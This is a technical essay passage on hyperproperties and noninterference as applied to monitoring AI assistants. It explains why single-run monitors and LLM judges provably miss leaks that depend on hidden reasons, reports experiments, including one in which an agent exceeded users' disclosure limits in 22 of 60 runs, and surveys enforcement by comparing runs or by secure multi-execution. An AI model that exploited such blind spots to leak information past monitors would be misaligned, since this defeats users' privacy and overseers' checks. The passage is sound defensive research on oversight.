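*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides the theory for such rules. An ordinary property is a set of traces, whereas a hyperproperty $H$ is a set of sets of traces. If $T$ is the set of all traces a system can produce, the system complies when $T \in H$, so whether one trace is acceptable can depend on which others are possible.

The standard example is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. It requires that secret inputs not affect public outputs. In their version, deleting every command issued by users with high clearance must not change what users with low clearance observe.

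Some hyperproperties have a counterpart to the bad prefix. Let $M$ be a finite set of finite traces, and write $M \le T$ if every trace in $M$ is the beginning of some trace in $T$. Then $H$ is $k$-safety when

$$T \notin H \Rightarrow \exists M \le T:\ |M| \le k \ \wedge\ \forall T':\ M \le T' \Rightarrow T' \notin H.$$

In words, at most $k$ partial runs are enough to prove a violation, and no further runs can undo it. With $k = 1$ this is an ordinary safety property. Noninterference for a deterministic system is 2-safety, because two runs that differ only in their secret inputs but produce different public outputs prove a violation.

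Showing a violation of other rules takes more runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never output all of them across its executions. If each run outputs one share, it takes $k$ runs to break the rule. *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties* (2012) also shows that, for one measure of leakage, a cap of $q$ bits is $(\lfloor 2^q \rfloor + 1)$-safety, so three runs are enough to show that a system exceeds a one-bit cap.

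A gate can enforce the rule about shares by keeping a log across runs and refusing to release the last share. Rule B's daily cap needs the same kind of log if the assistant starts a new run for each request. Rule F is harder because the user has only one calendar for that Tuesday. If the nine o'clock slot holds an interview, the run with the team meeting never takes place, so no log contains it.

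### Why a single-run monitor detects nothing

Pandey and colleagues write rules like F as a condition on every pair of traces $t$ and $t'$ in $T$:

$$\mathrm{low}(t) = \mathrm{low}(t') \wedge D(\mathrm{hi}(t)) = D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \Rightarrow \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

Here $\mathrm{low}(t)$ is the request and other non-sensitive input, $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ is the calendar, and $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ is the reply. The function $D$ picks out the calendar information the assistant may use, in this case which slots are free. The function $\alpha$ picks out the parts of the reply that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered and any reason given. The two runs in the table agree on everything left of the arrow but differ on the right, so together they break the rule.

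Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule. Suppose an agent can produce only one trace, $t$. The agent complies, because the only pair to check is $t$ with itself, and both disclose the same thing. An alarm on $t$ would therefore be false for that agent. This holds for every trace, so the monitor can never raise an alarm. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor decides, so a more capable model would not help.

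Under the theorem, an alarm is false if an agent that complies with F could have sent the same message. Suppose the assistant writes "She has a job interview at nine." An agent that sent this sentence whatever the calendar contained would comply with F, so an alarm here would be false. A well-designed gate would still block the sentence, under rule D or a rule against quoting calendar entries. The theorem matters most for replies such as "eleven o'clock", which look harmless on their own.

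It also requires two possible traces that agree on the request and on the authorised information but differ in what they disclose. Otherwise every agent complies and there is no violation to detect. When F is combined with other rules, both traces must also comply with those rules. Suppose another rule requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, and $\alpha$ covers only the slots offered. The free slots then determine the disclosure, so a gate that enforces the earliest-slot rule on single runs also enforces F.

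### Agents that act randomly

The formula is too strict for an agent that makes random choices. An assistant that offers ten or eleven by coin toss, regardless of its hidden reasons, reveals nothing about those reasons, but it can produce two matching runs with different offers. Pandey and colleagues therefore require only that each disclosure be equally likely whatever the hidden reasons are. Clarkson and Schneider define a similar property, probabilistic noninterference. *PACE* (2026), a defence applied at an agent's tool calls, uses it as a standard for comparison but does not claim to achieve it.

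Generalized noninterference, an older definition for nondeterministic systems, is based on a weaker requirement, that every offer remain *possible* whatever the reasons are. An assistant could satisfy it and still tell the colleague a great deal, for example by offering eleven in 1% of cases when there is a team meeting and in 99% when there is an interview. The requirement is also not $k$-safety for any $k$, as *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) notes, because an additional run can always supply a missing possibility.

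Blocking calls can break a rule of this kind, although it never breaks an ordinary safety property. Suppose the assistant offers ten or eleven o'clock at random, and someone adds a gate that refuses ten o'clock after any confidential appointment. Anyone offered ten o'clock can then infer that there was no such appointment.

For random agents, a single run cannot show whether the rule holds, because an agent that leaks and one that doesn't could both produce the same run. Comparing runs helps, but gives only statistical evidence. Xu (2026) calculates in *The Oversight Gap* that if the hidden information changes the probability of some reply by $\varepsilon$, detecting the change takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs under each condition. If an interview raises the chance of an eleven o'clock offer from 50% to 60%, detecting this takes some multiple of 100 runs with the interview and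 as many without. Detecting a shift of one percentage point takes some multiple of 10,000 runs under each condition.

### Judges given one run or two

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models each judge ten versions of the calendar example three times. The versions differed in slots, reasons and wording. When the judges checked one call at a time, eight never blocked the violating runs. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a call in 3 of 30 cases, but also in 1 of 30 harmless controls. All nine always blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider.

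Given both runs together, eight of the nine judges flagged all 30 cases, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 17. The step-by-step result is unsurprising because the judges could not see the second run. The paired result is more informative, but the experiment included no harmless pairs, so it does not measure how often the judges would raise false alarms.

Xu's experiments do measure false alarms, though with older models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4. In each test, an assistant that serves several customers states a personal detail that may come from another customer's record. Xu chose the details so that a single reply gives no clue to their source. A second run repeats the request after the other customer's data has changed, so a different answer reveals the leak. Each score below is the average of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean runs approved, so guessing scores 50%.

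| What the monitor works from | Average score |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine the other | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% |
| Two real runs and a rule for comparing them | 90.0% |

Imagining the second run didn't help because the models usually repeated the detail they had already read. Their guesses matched the real second answer only 1.2% of the time.

A single run can still hold evidence when the leak looks odd. If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probability distributions of clean and leaking runs, Xu shows that the best possible score from one run is

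$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A customer who asks for a delivery address and is told "O+" has plainly received the wrong data. A 20-line program caught every leak of this kind, while the nine models averaged only 60.9%. For seven of them, one extra sentence asking whether the answer was the right kind of value raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%. So the models were missing some leaks that one run did reveal, which better instructions can fix, in addition to those that no instructions can.

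### What real agents did

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether agents commit such violations. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task for 80 episodes, keeping the free slots fixed and changing only the hidden reason. They found no leak, but a true rate of up to 3.7% per episode is still plausible.

Their first analysis had found a signal, but it came from a word count, and the slots offered were identical in both conditions. They dismissed the signal because their $\alpha$ covers the content of an offer and ignores its phrasing, which is reasonable for this policy. But if an assistant's wording varied reliably with the reason, an attentive colleague could learn something from it. A finding of "no leak" therefore applies only to the features that someone chose to compare.

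A separate task tested a rule that a single-run monitor can handle. The user consents to a limited amount of disclosure, and several small disclosures can together exceed the limit even if each is acceptable alone. Without a guard, the open model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that checked each call against the user's purpose, it still did so in 20, which was not a detectable improvement. A guard that tracked cumulative disclosure eliminated these failures and blocked none of the harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma 4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard. This rule resembles the daily cap in B, and the result provides no evidence about rules like F.

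Existing guardrails do not compare runs. Pandey and colleagues rated six of them, including CaMeL and Fides, on eight types of violation. Fides and SAFEFLOW covered the most, with seven types each, but none of the six covered the eighth, dependence on hidden reasons. The researchers based these ratings on the published designs and did not run the software. Bugs could make a real system worse than its rating, but by the theorem, no system could detect the eighth type without comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

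### Enforcing a stricter rule

A gate can guarantee F by enforcing a single-run rule that implies it. Schneider noted in 2000 that monitors said to prevent information flow work this way. The simplest such rule blocks every reply after the assistant has read the private reasons. Under that rule, the email assistant could never answer a meeting request, because it has the whole calendar in its context from the start.

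Taint tracking normally blocks less, but it misses this leak. The eleven o'clock slot comes from the list of free slots, which the assistant may disclose, so no secret value reaches the reply. The secret affects only which of two permitted values the assistant chooses. Tracking the secret's effect on choices as well would again block nearly everything after the assistant reads the reasons.

The earliest-slot rule is much easier to enforce. The gate can check each offer against the free slots and insert it into a fixed sentence, so that the wording can't leak anything either. But the assistant can no longer choose which time to suggest.

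### Comparing runs

In theory, treating several runs as one turns a relational rule into an ordinary one. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfies a $k$-safety hyperproperty exactly when $k$ side-by-side copies of it satisfy a corresponding safety property. For rule F, a monitor could read two runs in step and look for a bad prefix of the pair. Pandey and colleagues found their example pairs similarly, by using a solver to search two copies of a small model for matching authorised inputs and different disclosures.

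*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies monitors that also correct the outputs. For a known number of parallel runs, the paper's method computes a shield-like strategy by solving a game over all the runs. In one test, building and solving the game for two runs took 313 seconds, and checking and correcting 10,000 steps then took about 0.15 seconds. With more than two runs, construction did not finish within two hours.

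Policies that span consecutive runs are harder to enforce, because what the system disclosed in earlier runs limits what it may disclose later. Coenen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a policy is enforceable. They give algorithms that guarantee the current run will end in compliance, but not that the next one can comply.

The gate can enforce Rule F simply by recording the first offer for each combination of request and free slots and making later runs repeat it. But the same combination may rarely come up again, and the first offer may have depended on an interview. In that case, the recorded runs would comply with F even though a colleague had learned something about the interview.

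An auditor can avoid this by creating the missing run. On a test copy, the auditor gives the assistant the same request and free slots but different reasons. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses such paired controls to test a version of noninterference that permits some leakage. Searching old recordings is less suitable for F because matching pairs are rare, but it can find other failures. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) gives misuse campaigns and covert sabotage as settings where some failures show only across several traces. An audit does not prevent violations while the agent is in use, and a good result for one model may not hold for its successor.

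The auditor also has to decide which differences count. In Xu's tests, comparing only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail, but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A broad comparison caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but flagged 75.7% of clean cases, because the assistant worded its replies differently each time. For the calendar, comparing only the offered slots would miss a remark such as "she has a big morning".

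A live gate could make the same comparison before each reply goes out, but this requires a second run, which must not send emails or move money. Suppose the gate reruns the assistant with every reason replaced by "team meeting" and blocks the reply if the offers differ. The colleague then gets a reply when the reason is a team meeting but none when it is an interview, so the missing reply reveals the interview. Coenen and colleagues make the general point that shutting a system down can itself leak information.

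### Replying without the secret

The gate can avoid revealing information through its silence by always sending the reply from the run without the real reasons. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, by Devriese and Piessens, generalizes this idea by running a program once for each level of secrecy. The public run receives default values in place of secret inputs, and only this run may produce public outputs, so those outputs cannot depend on the secrets.

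Devriese and Piessens prove that secure multi-execution does not change the behavior of a program that already complied, for terminating runs in a simple deterministic language. This result is consistent with the theorem of Pandey and colleagues because secure multi-execution prevents violations without having to detect them. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), every known way to enforce noninterference without false alarms relies on multiple executions. The obvious drawback is the extra computing time or memory, but some of the JavaScript programs that Devriese and Piessens tested ran faster because the separate runs could wait for inputs and outputs in parallel.

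Tool calls that both do something and return a result are harder to handle. If each run opened a confirmation window, the user would have to answer the same question several times. Devriese and Piessens therefore have only the lower-level run open the window, and the higher-level runs reuse the answer. This works if every run makes the same request, but two runs of a language model may make different ones, and a mismatch over a bank transfer could mean the user pays twice or not at all.

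The scheduling task needs only one run. The harness can replace the calendar with a tool that returns "free" or "busy" for each slot. The run that writes the reply must have no access to other private data, including the mailbox, which probably contains the interview invitation. The guarantee then also holds for random agents and doesn't require judging wording. But the assistant can no longer keep an hour clear after the interview unless the user marks that hour as busy.

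### Averages and probabilities

Some rules concern how a system behaves on average. Clarkson and Schneider point out that requiring a mean response time under one second in each run is a property of single traces, while requiring it over all runs is not, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast. No finite set of runs can prove that the second rule has been violated, since further fast runs could always bring the mean below one second. The second rule is therefore a liveness hyperproperty, which extends the idea of liveness from single traces to sets of traces.

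Limits on probability, such as "at most 1% of runs may end in a mistaken payment", raise a similar difficulty because no single run can violate them. Heck and colleagues' coin-toss example showed why a shield cannot enforce such a limit without sometimes interfering with agents that already comply.

As with rule F, a gate can enforce a stricter rule instead. If no response may take longer than a second, the average can't exceed a second either. For rules about the runs that actually happen, the gate can also keep a count across runs. Suppose at most 2% of transfers may go out without a second check by the user. A gate that keeps the share at or below 2% after every transfer never breaks the rule, but it refuses any unchecked transfer until 49 checked ones have gone through, even if hundreds of checked transfers would have followed.
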